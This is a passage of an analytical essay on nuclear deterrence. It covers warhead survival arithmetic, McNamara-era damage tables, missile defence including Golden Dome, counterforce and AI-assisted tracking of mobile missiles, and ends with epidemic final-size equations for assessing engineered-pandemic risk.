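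Even two surviving warheads leave the attacker at risk. The expected number of arrivals is 0.8, but the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent. The attacker also doesn't know beforehand how many warheads it will miss. If its strike destroys each of the 300 with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, there is still a 70 per cent chance that at least one lands. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, it would have to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 99.91 per cent. An attacker that fears losing a single city therefore needs a nearly perfect strike on hundreds of separate targets, with no chance to rehearse.

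As with interceptors, however, the result depends heavily on independence. In the example, if the 30 surviving warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them arrives is about one in 4.5 million. But all 30 may wait for the same order. If the first strike kills everyone who can give it, or cuts every line of communication, none of them leaves. Warheads also share submarines and airfields, so they tend to survive or be destroyed in groups. Wohlstetter was right to list the order to retaliate as a separate hurdle, because it is the one that can reduce the whole product to zero at once.

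American planners estimated what it cost to make missiles able to survive an attack. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload on Minuteman II missiles in fixed underground silos and on Polaris missiles in submarines.

| Ten-year cost per thousand pounds of payload ($ million) | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
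|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| On alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Reliable and surviving a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Reliable and surviving a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

Minuteman cost about a third as much as Polaris per unit of payload the United States owned, but nearly twice as much per unit that would survive a heavy attack. The jump from 6.2 to 62 implies that the attack would destroy nine tenths of the alert silo-based payload, the same share as in the worked example. Less than half of the submarines' payload was both on alert and reliable at any given time, but McNamara expected all of that portion to survive a Soviet attack.

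### How much destruction was enough

A planner must decide how much damage would deter before calculating how many warheads must arrive. In November 1962 McNamara told President Kennedy that the question of how much was enough had no precise answer. As McKinzie and colleagues report, he thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing 25 per cent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two thirds of Soviet industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to do this even after a surprise attack. Any further increase in offensive forces then had to be justified by how much it would limit damage to the United States.

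He later gave the following estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities. The last column assumes that the Soviet Union had built fallout shelters across the country.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths with national shelters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 17 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 32 |
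| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 51 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 74 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 87 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 95 |

Four hundred warheads meet both parts of the 1962 standard. Another 400 would raise deaths by eleven percentage points and industrial damage by only three. The first 100 warheads would kill about 250,000 people each, warheads 401 to 800 about 65,000 each, and the last 400 about 22,500 each.

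The curve flattens because people and factories are concentrated. A planner who wants to kill as many people as possible starts with the largest cities, and each later warhead goes to a smaller one. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads the targets would be cities with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. Industry is even more concentrated, so its curve flattens sooner. Larger bombs also bring diminishing returns, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. A one-megaton weapon devastates only about 4.6 times the area that a 100-kiloton weapon does.

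A side that can deliver 800 warheads has twice the force of a side that can deliver 400, but it can't do nearly twice the damage. This is the basis for the claim that superiority stops mattering. The extra 400 warheads would still kill 26 million more people, a catastrophe that the planner's phrase "little more" understates.

Shelters for the whole population would reduce deaths, but an attacker could offset them by delivering more warheads. Interpolating between the rows of McNamara's table gives roughly 330 delivered warheads to kill a quarter of the population without national shelters and 560 with them, a difference of about 230.

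The table counts only delivered warheads. In the worked example, one warhead in 25 arrives, so a state would need 10,000 to deliver 400. If half its force survived the first strike instead of a tenth, it would need 2,000. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) gives the number of weapons carried by American forces on alert as more than 2,200, averaging over a megaton each. The United States could therefore have lost four fifths of its alert weapons from all causes and still delivered 400.

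McKinzie and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeated the exercise with modern weapons and Russia's 1999 population. In one scenario, 150 single-warhead Minuteman III missiles strike cities throughout Russia. In the other, one Trident submarine fires 192 larger warheads at European Russia. The submarine does little better despite having more warheads, because all eight on a missile have to land fairly close together. Sending a missile to an isolated city like Murmansk would waste most of them.

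Their results depend heavily on what they assume about how people die in a nuclear attack. For the 150 Minuteman warheads, exploding in the air, they calculated 56 million deaths if the explosions set off mass fires, 32 million using a standard blast model, and 9.4 million if everybody were inside a reinforced concrete building, an assumption they called highly conservative. Nobody has tested any of these models on a modern city.

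They then used the mass-fire radius to count how many 475-kiloton warheads would threaten a quarter of each country's population: 51 for Russia, 124 for the United States, 368 for China and only four for North Korea. The United States had 1.7 times as many people as Russia but would take 2.4 times as many warheads, because fewer of its people lived in dense urban centres. The threshold therefore varies between target countries for reasons unrelated to military strength.

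None of these calculations shows how much damage is enough to deter. The Pentagon changed its standard several times. By November 1963 it was the destruction of 150 cities, 30 per cent of the population (68 million people), half of industry, and the Soviet government and military controls. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon used that version to question whether the country needed more than the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved. His question was part of a package that would save $571 million in the 1965 budget. The standard later fell to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. In the late 1970s the Secretary of Defense expressed it as at least 200 major Soviet cities.

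In their 1971 book, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked on these questions in the Pentagon, openly described the standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the President and Congress had accepted. They also said that paying for damage beyond it would bring sharply diminishing returns. The standard settled near the bend in the casualty curve, where more warheads became poor value. But that bend depended on where Soviet citizens lived, so it can't be used to determine what Soviet leaders feared.

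Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted from 2,400 to 10,000.

Bundy thought that far less would deter. In a 1969 article he argued that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. By that standard the 12 arriving warheads are plenty, though by McNamara's they are far too few against a large country. History can't easily settle this, because we can't know whether a war would have happened if one side had been able to kill only five million people. Bundy's view seems more plausible than McNamara's for a leader deciding calmly whether to start a war, but less so for one who believes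 that war is coming anyway and wants to limit the damage by striking first.

### Why a defence of cities must be nearly perfect

The choice of standard also determines what a missile defence has to achieve. McNamara considered trying to keep American deaths very low even in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, however the Soviet Union responded to the defence. He rejected this as very expensive and probably infeasible, because he thought the attacker could respond too cheaply. In his draft memorandum he imagined a very extensive Soviet missile defence costing the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. The United States could preserve its assured destruction capability by spending $3.2 billion through 1972 on new submarine missiles carrying several warheads each, and about $200 million on devices to help Minuteman warheads get through.

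In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002 and has since aimed its defences mostly at countries with small arsenals, above all North Korea.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a revision of a 2022 study, examined whether this smaller task is feasible. The physicists considered defence over the next 15 years against either a single North Korean intercontinental missile or a salvo of ten in quick succession. They included decoys and other countermeasures but left out multiple and manoeuvring warheads, which North Korea had not yet shown it could put on missiles of this range. They did not consider Russian or Chinese forces.

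A defender has three chances to stop such a missile, each with its own difficulty.

During the boost phase, while its engines burn, a missile is bright, slow and still in one piece, but this phase lasts only three to five minutes for most current missiles. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds. The newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds and needs less preparation to launch. An interceptor has to be based near or above North Korea to reach either missile in that time.

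Then the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender has far more time, but with no air to slow light objects, decoys and debris travel along with the warhead. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system that now protects the continental United States, works in this phase.

In the last phase, the atmosphere strips away the lighter objects, but less than a minute remains, and an interceptor can protect only the area around it.

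The physicists concluded that, after more than 65 years and about $400 billion of spending on missile defence, no system had been shown to work against a realistic intercontinental threat. They judged the capabilities of current American systems to be low and likely to remain low for the next 15 years. Such a defence has harmful effects on the arms race from the start, but it "provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", they wrote, because a single warhead could kill a million people in a major American city.

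That statement is correct for their threshold, the loss of one city, which like Wilkening's standard allows no warhead through. The result changes if the threshold is ten million deaths. At a million deaths per warhead, a defence that stopped half the salvo would limit the toll to about five million. That defence would fail by any ordinary standard, but it would keep North Korea below this absolute threshold. Stopping half of a 1,000-warhead attack would not keep the toll below it.

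### Golden Dome and the value of limited defence

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome. His executive order called for a design to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, from Russia and China as well as smaller "rogue" states. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon estimates that its own programme will cost $185 billion over 10 years.

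The two sides have argued publicly about these numbers, but they are pricing different things. David Mosher, who leads the budget office's work on national security, told an audience that he knew nothing about what the Pentagon was building, and that knowing a little about it wouldn't change his estimate of what the order would cost (Federal News Network, *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback*, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, complains that the estimate is not for his system. In effect, both agree that $185 billion will not buy what the order describes.

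Most of the larger sum would go on space-based interceptors meant to hit missiles in the boost phase. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the budget office thought 7,800 satellites would be needed to engage just ten missiles launched almost together. So many are needed because nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. They also have to fly so low that they last only about five years, and the Pentagon would need to replace nearly 1,600 a year. The constellation would cost about $720 billion over 20 years, or $72 billion for each missile in the salvo. An enemy that can build another missile for less than that could add to its salvo for less than the United States would spend to counter the addition. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*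 notes that, in the budget office's view, even the full $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

The programme now has a narrower first task. Guetlein said on 17 September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect equipment the military already has. A second, due by 2035, is supposed to add lasers and other directed-energy weapons, better sensors and quantum technology.

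Progress is hard to judge from outside. Guetlein said that a July 2026 test, in which the military shot down every target it launched, proved that the early system would be effective. Federal News Network's account doesn't give the number of targets, and it contains no indication that they carried decoys, which the physicists expected to cause trouble. In August he announced that 12 contractors had passed the first tests for space-based interceptors. But Bloomberg later reported, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of that competition after the first stage. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

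Guetlein has told lawmakers that he does not know whether he can build such interceptors affordably at scale. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes him as saying that if he can't, "we will not go into production". Funding for the rest of the system is also uncertain. Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, and Trump asked for about $18 billion more through a party-line bill. In September the Republican leader of the Senate indicated that the bill was unlikely to pass, and the Democrats, many of whom doubt the need for the system, take control of Congress in January.

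People who favour a limited defence don't usually claim that it would make the United States invulnerable. McNamara himself wrote that forces for limiting damage "cannot and need not work with near perfection", and should insure against the most probable risks. According to the American Physical Society's summary of the Biden administration's 2022 missile defence review, a defence could deny an aggressor a small coercive strike, leave the aggressor unsure whether a limited attack would succeed, reassure allies that threats would not paralyse Washington, and save lives if deterrence failed. The Atlantic Council's article adds that the United States has only 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them, and that Russia and China are fielding weapons that are harder to intercept.

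The argument is strongest for decapitation, a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders before they can order a response. Every surviving warhead depends on that order. A defence around the command system can fail to save cities and even some command posts, as long as it leaves the attacker unsure of killing everyone who could give the order. Missile silos don't need a perfect defence either. McNamara considered defending Minuteman with up to 2,000 short-range and 500 longer-range interceptors, at about $5.3 billion, as a hedge against more accurate Soviet warheads. Saving half the silos would be enough, whereas a city defence that let half the warheads through would fail. Interceptors used this way support the nuclear revolution because they protect the ability to retaliate.

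City defences may undermine second-strike deterrence long before they could stop a full attack. If the state with 300 warheads fires first at a rival with 44 interceptors, 240 working warheads arrive, more than five for every interceptor, and the defence barely matters. If the rival strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the arsenal, its interceptors face only 24 working warheads and can fire nearly twice at each. The American Physical Society says people may see a limited defence as useful for, among other things, making a preventive or pre-emptive attack easier. A cautious planner in the weaker state has to assume the worst and build more warheads or hide them better.

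## Whether a stronger rival can disarm a nuclear state

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. If a stronger state could disarm its rival with such an attack, relative power would decide the outcome after all.

American planners took the possibility of disarming a nuclear rival seriously throughout the Cold War. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) concluded from declassified papers that American target plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s, and that the military command fully intended to strike pre-emptively. It is an open question whether civilian leaders would have given the order. Soviet doctrine also called for pre-emption, apparently until 1975.

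Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons against about 2,000 American ones. If an American strike had destroyed 90 per cent of 70 weapons, and 40 per cent of the rest had reached their targets, as in the earlier example, about three would have arrived. At up to a million deaths each, that is a horrifying toll but well short of ten million. So the Soviet Union may not yet have reached the absolute threshold against the United States, although its shorter-range weapons could have devastated Western Europe.

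By the mid-1970s most of this advantage had gone, in Leitenberg's judgement because the Soviet Union had built many more warheads and put its missiles in stronger silos. An American missile of moderate accuracy might well destroy a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, but it probably could not destroy one strengthened to withstand 2,000.

The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders never accepted the resulting stalemate as permanent. They kept competing for an advantage through the 1970s and used arms control to steer the competition towards technology, where the United States was stronger. Green traces the Carter administration's tougher targeting policy to new American readings of Soviet doctrine and civil defence, not to any new Soviet weapon. His account is good evidence that secure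 second-strike forces did not end nuclear competition. It is weaker evidence that a disarming strike would have worked, since governments can spend heavily on an advantage they never get.

### Accuracy against silos

The best-known modern case for counterforce comes from two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they argued that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia or China with a first strike. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction.) They modelled an attack on Russia because it had the largest arsenal after America's and was therefore the hardest case. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they explain that they used the same models that Cold War analysts had used to demonstrate stalemate. These models assign warheads to each target, then use the warheads'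 reliability, accuracy and explosive power to calculate how many targets survive.

Lieber and Press calculated that the strike could destroy Russia's whole long-range force. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a comment on a website that tracks Russian forces, stressed that they meant literally every launcher. But they assumed the strike would arrive without warning while Russia was on its normal peacetime footing, with most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile missiles in their bases. The result therefore depended on Russian neglect as well as American accuracy. Russia could correct some of that neglect by sending its submarines to sea.

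Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued more generally that technology is eroding every nuclear state's ability to protect its weapons. Their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017.

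The table applies these two figures to an attack on 200 silos, the size of force that Lieber and Press thought a plausible strike could now eliminate. It assumes warheads succeed or fail independently.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left at 9% per warhead | Silos left at 90% per warhead | Chance that no silo is left at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | almost nil |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
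| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 4 | 137 | 0.02 | 98% |

If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, 400 warheads fired at 200 silos would leave two intact. An attacker whose warheads had a 9 per cent chance would need 49 per silo, or 9,800 in all, to do as well. It could not use that many effectively, because the first explosions would wreck or deflect many of the later warheads. Better accuracy therefore did far more against silos than a larger arsenal could have.

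The 98 per cent in the last row assumes that warheads fail independently, as the interceptor calculations did for interceptors. Suppose a single guidance error could cut every warhead's chance of destroying its silo back to 9 per cent. If the chance of such an error is one in twenty, so is the attacker's risk of leaving 137 silos intact.

Greater accuracy can also reduce the deaths from a strike. Lieber and Press point out that an accurate attacker can use smaller weapons and create almost no fallout, which removes one reason for a leader to reject a strike. But they doubt that conventional bombs could replace nuclear ones. The most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of three to five tons of TNT, against about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon, so the conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly. Bad weather or jamming could make it miss.

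### Finding weapons that move

Accuracy is useless against a weapon the attacker cannot find, so a state whose silos have become vulnerable can put its missiles on trucks and submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think the task is getting easier because the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster.

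Artificial intelligence would help most with processing images and signals, a subject Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. The United States probably already collects more of both than its analysts can examine. China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, so an intelligence service has plenty of pictures to train a machine-learning system to recognise them. Winter-Levy thinks such a system could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and perhaps the area it has to hit, by orders of magnitude.

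How hard a mobile launcher is to hit depends partly on how far it can move after the attacker last sees it. If the warhead arrives 30 minutes after that sighting, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Updating the location until 15 minutes before impact cuts the area to a quarter, while doubling the launcher's speed quadruples it. Winter-Levy mentions faster driving as one of several cheap ways to make a first strike harder. Lalwani adds netting over roads, movement at night or under cloud, and decoy vehicles that the attacker must track and possibly strike. In a crisis the weaker state could also attack the satellites used to track its launchers, though that would be very provocative.

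Submarines are harder to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, radar cannot see far into seawater, and modern submarines make very little noise against a noisy background. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither detected the other. An AI system might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, or direct underwater drones that patrol continuously. But the submarine's owner can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if it missed a single boat. At the rates given earlier, 80 of those warheads would arrive and kill at least 40 million people.

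Yet submarines have not always been safe. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during the Cold War. Soviet boats were then noisier than American ones, and the American navy was better at listening. Even the most secure part of a second-strike force therefore depends on how well a country can hide its submarines relative to its rival's ability to find them.

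FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as evolving together. It is hard to predict which will be ahead in a given year. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks hiding missiles will stay easier than finding them. As long as it does, he expects no rational government to attempt a disarming strike, even with an AI as capable as people in every area. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next, and estimates that it would be able to disarm the rival two to five years after gaining that lead.

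The disagreement is partly about whether thinking or building takes longer. A better algorithm can spread through an intelligence service in weeks, but a network of sensors across an ocean takes years to make and install. The defender can likewise buy netting and decoys quickly but needs many years to design a quieter submarine. An AI lead would therefore help the attacker most where it already has the sensors and lacks only the ability to interpret their data. This seems to fit the hunt for launchers on land better than the hunt for submarines.

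### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker may not have to find the weapons if it can stop the order to fire them. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive any attack, but the people inside still need a link to their forces. Leitenberg observed that an attack on command and control could be much smaller than an attack on the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on command and control networks perhaps the most plausible way for AI to undermine retaliation.

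The obvious precaution is an air gap, which keeps command networks physically separate from other computers. Weisiger thinks even a very capable AI would have no reliable way to cross one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also points to air gaps, and doubts that more speculative methods, such as tiny drones that block the launch mechanisms, would reach every weapon. Delaney thinks such an attempt could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

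A state can also give its forces more than one way to receive the order. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of cutting each link and the links fail independently, it has a one in eight chance of cutting them all when there are three, and a one in 64 chance when there are six. Some states also make their forces less dependent on receiving an order at all. British prime ministers write a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. Such arrangements make decapitation much less attractive, but they also leave fewer people able to prevent a mistaken launch.

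### A strike that nobody can rehearse

An attacker can test a missile on a range and a sensor on its own submarines, but not the whole plan, in which hundreds of weapons have to work at once against an enemy trying to disrupt it. It also cannot safely test its malware on the real command network, because the victim might notice and repair the flaw. Leitenberg found that Cold War estimates of how well a counterforce attack would work varied enormously, partly because nobody knew how accurate or reliable missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch.

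Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. He might not believe it. Even if he did, he would have to risk his own country's cities on a system that had never done this before. A more intelligent system would have the same problem, because it could gain experience of attacking this enemy only by attacking. Weisiger says of war in general that such a system might find the best gamble available but could not make the outcome certain.

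This argument gives strong grounds for expecting a cautious leader not to attack in peacetime. It is much less reassuring to the weaker state, which also cannot test in advance whether its arsenal would survive an attack. Winter-Levy notes that a rival's new AI tools for processing intelligence might be nearly invisible from outside, whereas everybody would notice a vast new network of sensors or interceptors. So a state may overestimate or underestimate how easy its missiles have become to find.

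A nuclear state that fears being disarmed can prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. The missiles then don't have to survive the attack, but a false alarm could start a war. A counterforce capability can therefore make nuclear war more likely even if its owner never intends to use it.

### Ten million deaths instead of a hundred million

Even a strike that fails to disarm the enemy may save many lives on the attacker's side. Reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war is called damage limitation, and it can combine counterforce with missile defence and shelters. Cutting a country's death toll from 100 million to ten million would save 90 million people and could determine whether the country recovered. A leader who believed war was already unavoidable would have good reason to care about that difference.

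Lieber and Press think leaders may well find themselves in that position. They see a conventional war that a weaker nuclear state is losing as the most likely path to nuclear use. Its rulers can expect prison or death if they are defeated, so they may fire a few nuclear weapons to force a ceasefire. Lieber and Press want the United States to be able to destroy the state's remaining weapons at that point. Keith Payne, in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *2016 United States Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium Special Edition* (2016), similarly objects that a force designed only to destroy cities would leave a president with miserable choices once deterrence had failed, because using it would invite the same in return. Payne admits that there may be little hope of limiting such a war.

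In McNamara's table of Soviet deaths, about 960 arriving warheads kill 100 million people, but 40 aimed at the largest cities are enough to kill ten million. To achieve that tenfold reduction in deaths, the defender would therefore have to stop about 96 per cent of the warheads.

Critics of damage limitation mostly accept that saving lives in a nuclear war would be worthwhile, but deny that the prospect of doing so would change a leader's decision to go to war. If losing even one city is too much, as Bundy thought, then a war that kills ten million people is unacceptable. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) advised the United States against seeking a damage-limitation capability towards China. One reason to avoid such a capability is that it works best when used first, which gives both sides a motive to act quickly in a crisis.

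The two positions are more compatible than the debate suggests. The ability to save 90 million lives could matter enormously once a war has begun, even if it doesn't make starting one sensible. But governments must build this capability beforehand, when their rivals cannot tell whether it will be used to limit the damage from a war or to start one. Lieber and Press concede that American efforts to neutralise other countries' deterrents are "inherently threatening to those states".

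Paul Nitze, an American official who worked on nuclear policy for decades, thought an attacker might win without greatly limiting the damage it could suffer in return. He argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its force. The United States would still have enough weapons on submarines and bombers to devastate Soviet cities, but would not dare use them, because the Soviets would have kept enough in reserve to destroy American cities in return. Bundy and Brodie were among those who replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. In Nitze's scenario, the United States would remain well above the absolute threshold, since it could still kill tens of millions of people, so he was disputing only the assumption that a state with that power would use it.

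### Why small arsenals are the most exposed

When a rival improves its first strike, a nuclear state needs more warheads to stay over the threshold. The next table shows how many it must own before the strike to be able to kill ten million people afterwards, with reliability and interception rates unchanged.

| Share of the arsenal the first strike destroys | Warheads needed at 1 million deaths per arrival | Warheads needed at 500,000 deaths per arrival |
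|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 500 |
| 95% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2,500 | 5,000 |

If the attacker's success rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the defender needs ten times as many warheads to reach the same threshold. A state with several thousand warheads can absorb most of that change, but a state with 300 reaches the threshold at 90 per cent only on the higher estimate of deaths, and at 95 per cent it falls short on both estimates. Small arsenals also tend to occupy fewer bases and use fewer kinds of launcher, which makes the attacker's task easier.

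China's forces show how quickly the position can change. In 2006 Lieber and Press described Chinese modernisation as glacial. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they expected China's deliverable warheads to rise from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's warheads, seven would arrive from a force of 350, 14 from 700 and 30 from 1,500. At a million deaths each, China would cross the threshold somewhere between 350 and 700 warheads. But if the strike destroyed 99 per cent, only six would arrive even from a force of 1,500.

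Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, because cuts leave an attacker fewer targets while the means of attack improve. Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that improvement in many technologies does not prove that a dramatically new era has begun. They wanted much stronger evidence before giving up on arms reductions. Their objection has force, because Lieber and Press's calculations are most convincing for fixed silos, and a state can choose to base its weapons elsewhere. Lieber and Press themselves say that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation.

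A small state may not have enough time to adapt. Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt, which is the same comparison as in the timing model of attack and defence. If a rival learns to find a state's mobile launchers this year and the state needs three years to build better decoys and communications, the state may spend those three years below the threshold. Even one submarine at sea that the rival could not follow would make the state much safer. If a strike destroyed everything on land, a submarine carrying 50 warheads could still deliver 20, assuming the same losses to faults and interceptors. At half a million deaths per warhead, that is enough to kill ten million people.

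## Engineered pandemics

A contagious disease can kill millions of people without a large stockpile of weapons, because each infected person can infect others. To kill ten million people with nuclear weapons, a state needs ten or twenty warheads to reach their targets, and it has to keep many more safe until then. An epidemic would spread just as fast if the attacker went bankrupt or died the day after releasing the pathogen. The victims' military strength would not slow it either, because weapons can't stop an infection from passing between two people in an office, and soldiers in crowded barracks catch diseases easily.

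This is true only of diseases that pass from person to person. Anthrax almost never does, so the number of people it can kill depends on how much of it the attacker has, as with bombs or poison gas.

### How far an epidemic spreads

The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is yet immune or protected. If R0 is above one, cases multiply until so many people have had the disease that it runs short of new ones to infect. The share of the population that catches it by the end, z, satisfies

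z = 1 − exp(−R0 · z)

*Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) explains this as a consistency condition. If a share z of a large population catches the disease, and each case exposes R0 people on average, the average person is exposed R0 · z times. If the exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0 · z), which must equal 1 − z, the share who escape. For example, if R0 is 2 and 80 per cent catch the disease, the average person is exposed 1.6 times, and exp(−1.6) is about 0.20, which matches the 20 per cent who escaped.

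The last column of the table applies the equation to a world of 8.2 billion people.

| R0 | Share who catch the disease | Deaths per 1,000 infections that would kill ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 94% | 1.3 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.2 |

A disease that kills about two in every thousand people it infects is enough for a catastrophe if nobody stops its spread. A natural virus has already caused a catastrophe even though the world tried hard to contain it. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

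The equation has no term for the attacker's investment. In the earlier notation, F(A, D) no longer depends on A once the epidemic is established, only on the disease and the defence.

The equation simplifies a good deal by treating everyone as equally easy to infect and equally likely to meet everyone else. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, a uniform population has the largest epidemic, so real differences between people should make the total smaller. People also stay at home when they are frightened, which should reduce it further.

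Chance also affects whether an outbreak becomes an epidemic. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) explains that if an epidemic happens, its final size depends only on R0, not on how unevenly people spread the disease. If R0 is 2 but a small minority of patients cause nearly all the infections (a dispersion parameter of 0.1, a typical value for such superspreading), an outbreak that starts with one case dies out by itself about 89 per cent of the time. Once there are 100 separate cases, the chance of this is below one in 100,000.

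### Fifty days to ten million cases

Suppose an outbreak has reached 100 cases and doubles every three days. At that rate, it would reach ten million cases after 16.6 doublings, or about 50 days, and a billion cases about 20 days later. If one infected person in a hundred dies, that would mean ten million deaths.

The fastest vaccine ever developed for a new disease took 326 days to get from a published genome to authorisation. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave its first trial volunteer a dose 65 days later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. At the end of 2021, about two in five people in the world had still not had a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

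Governments and drug companies have since backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a threat, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports that the secretariat thinks the goal is out of reach in many regions.

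Even if a vaccine took only 100 days, the epidemic in the example would reach ten million cases in half that time, so other measures would have to slow it down. Keeping cases below ten million until day 100 would require stretching the doubling time from three days to six. Keeping them below that level until day 326 would require a doubling time of nearly 20 days. If R0 is 3 and every case infects others after the same interval, this means blocking about 42 per cent of transmission for the shorter wait and about 61 per cent for the longer one. A faster vaccine would therefore make it much easier to slow the epidemic enough, but other measures would still be needed. The calculation also understates the delay, because after a regulator approves the vaccine, factories have to make billions of doses and people need time to develop immunity.

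### The defence has a threshold too

If protective measures block a share f of transmission, each case infects R0(1 − f) people on average. The epidemic shrinks once this number is below one, which happens when

f > 1 − 1/R0

The measures must block more than 67 per cent of transmission at an R0 of 3, and more than 90 per cent at an R0 of 10. The next table gives the share of the population that would catch the disease if the measures stayed in place throughout.

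| Transmission blocked | Infected at R0 = 3 | Infected at R0 = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 58% | 99% |
| 60% | 31% | 98% |
| 70% | almost nobody | 94% |
| 80% | almost nobody | 80% |
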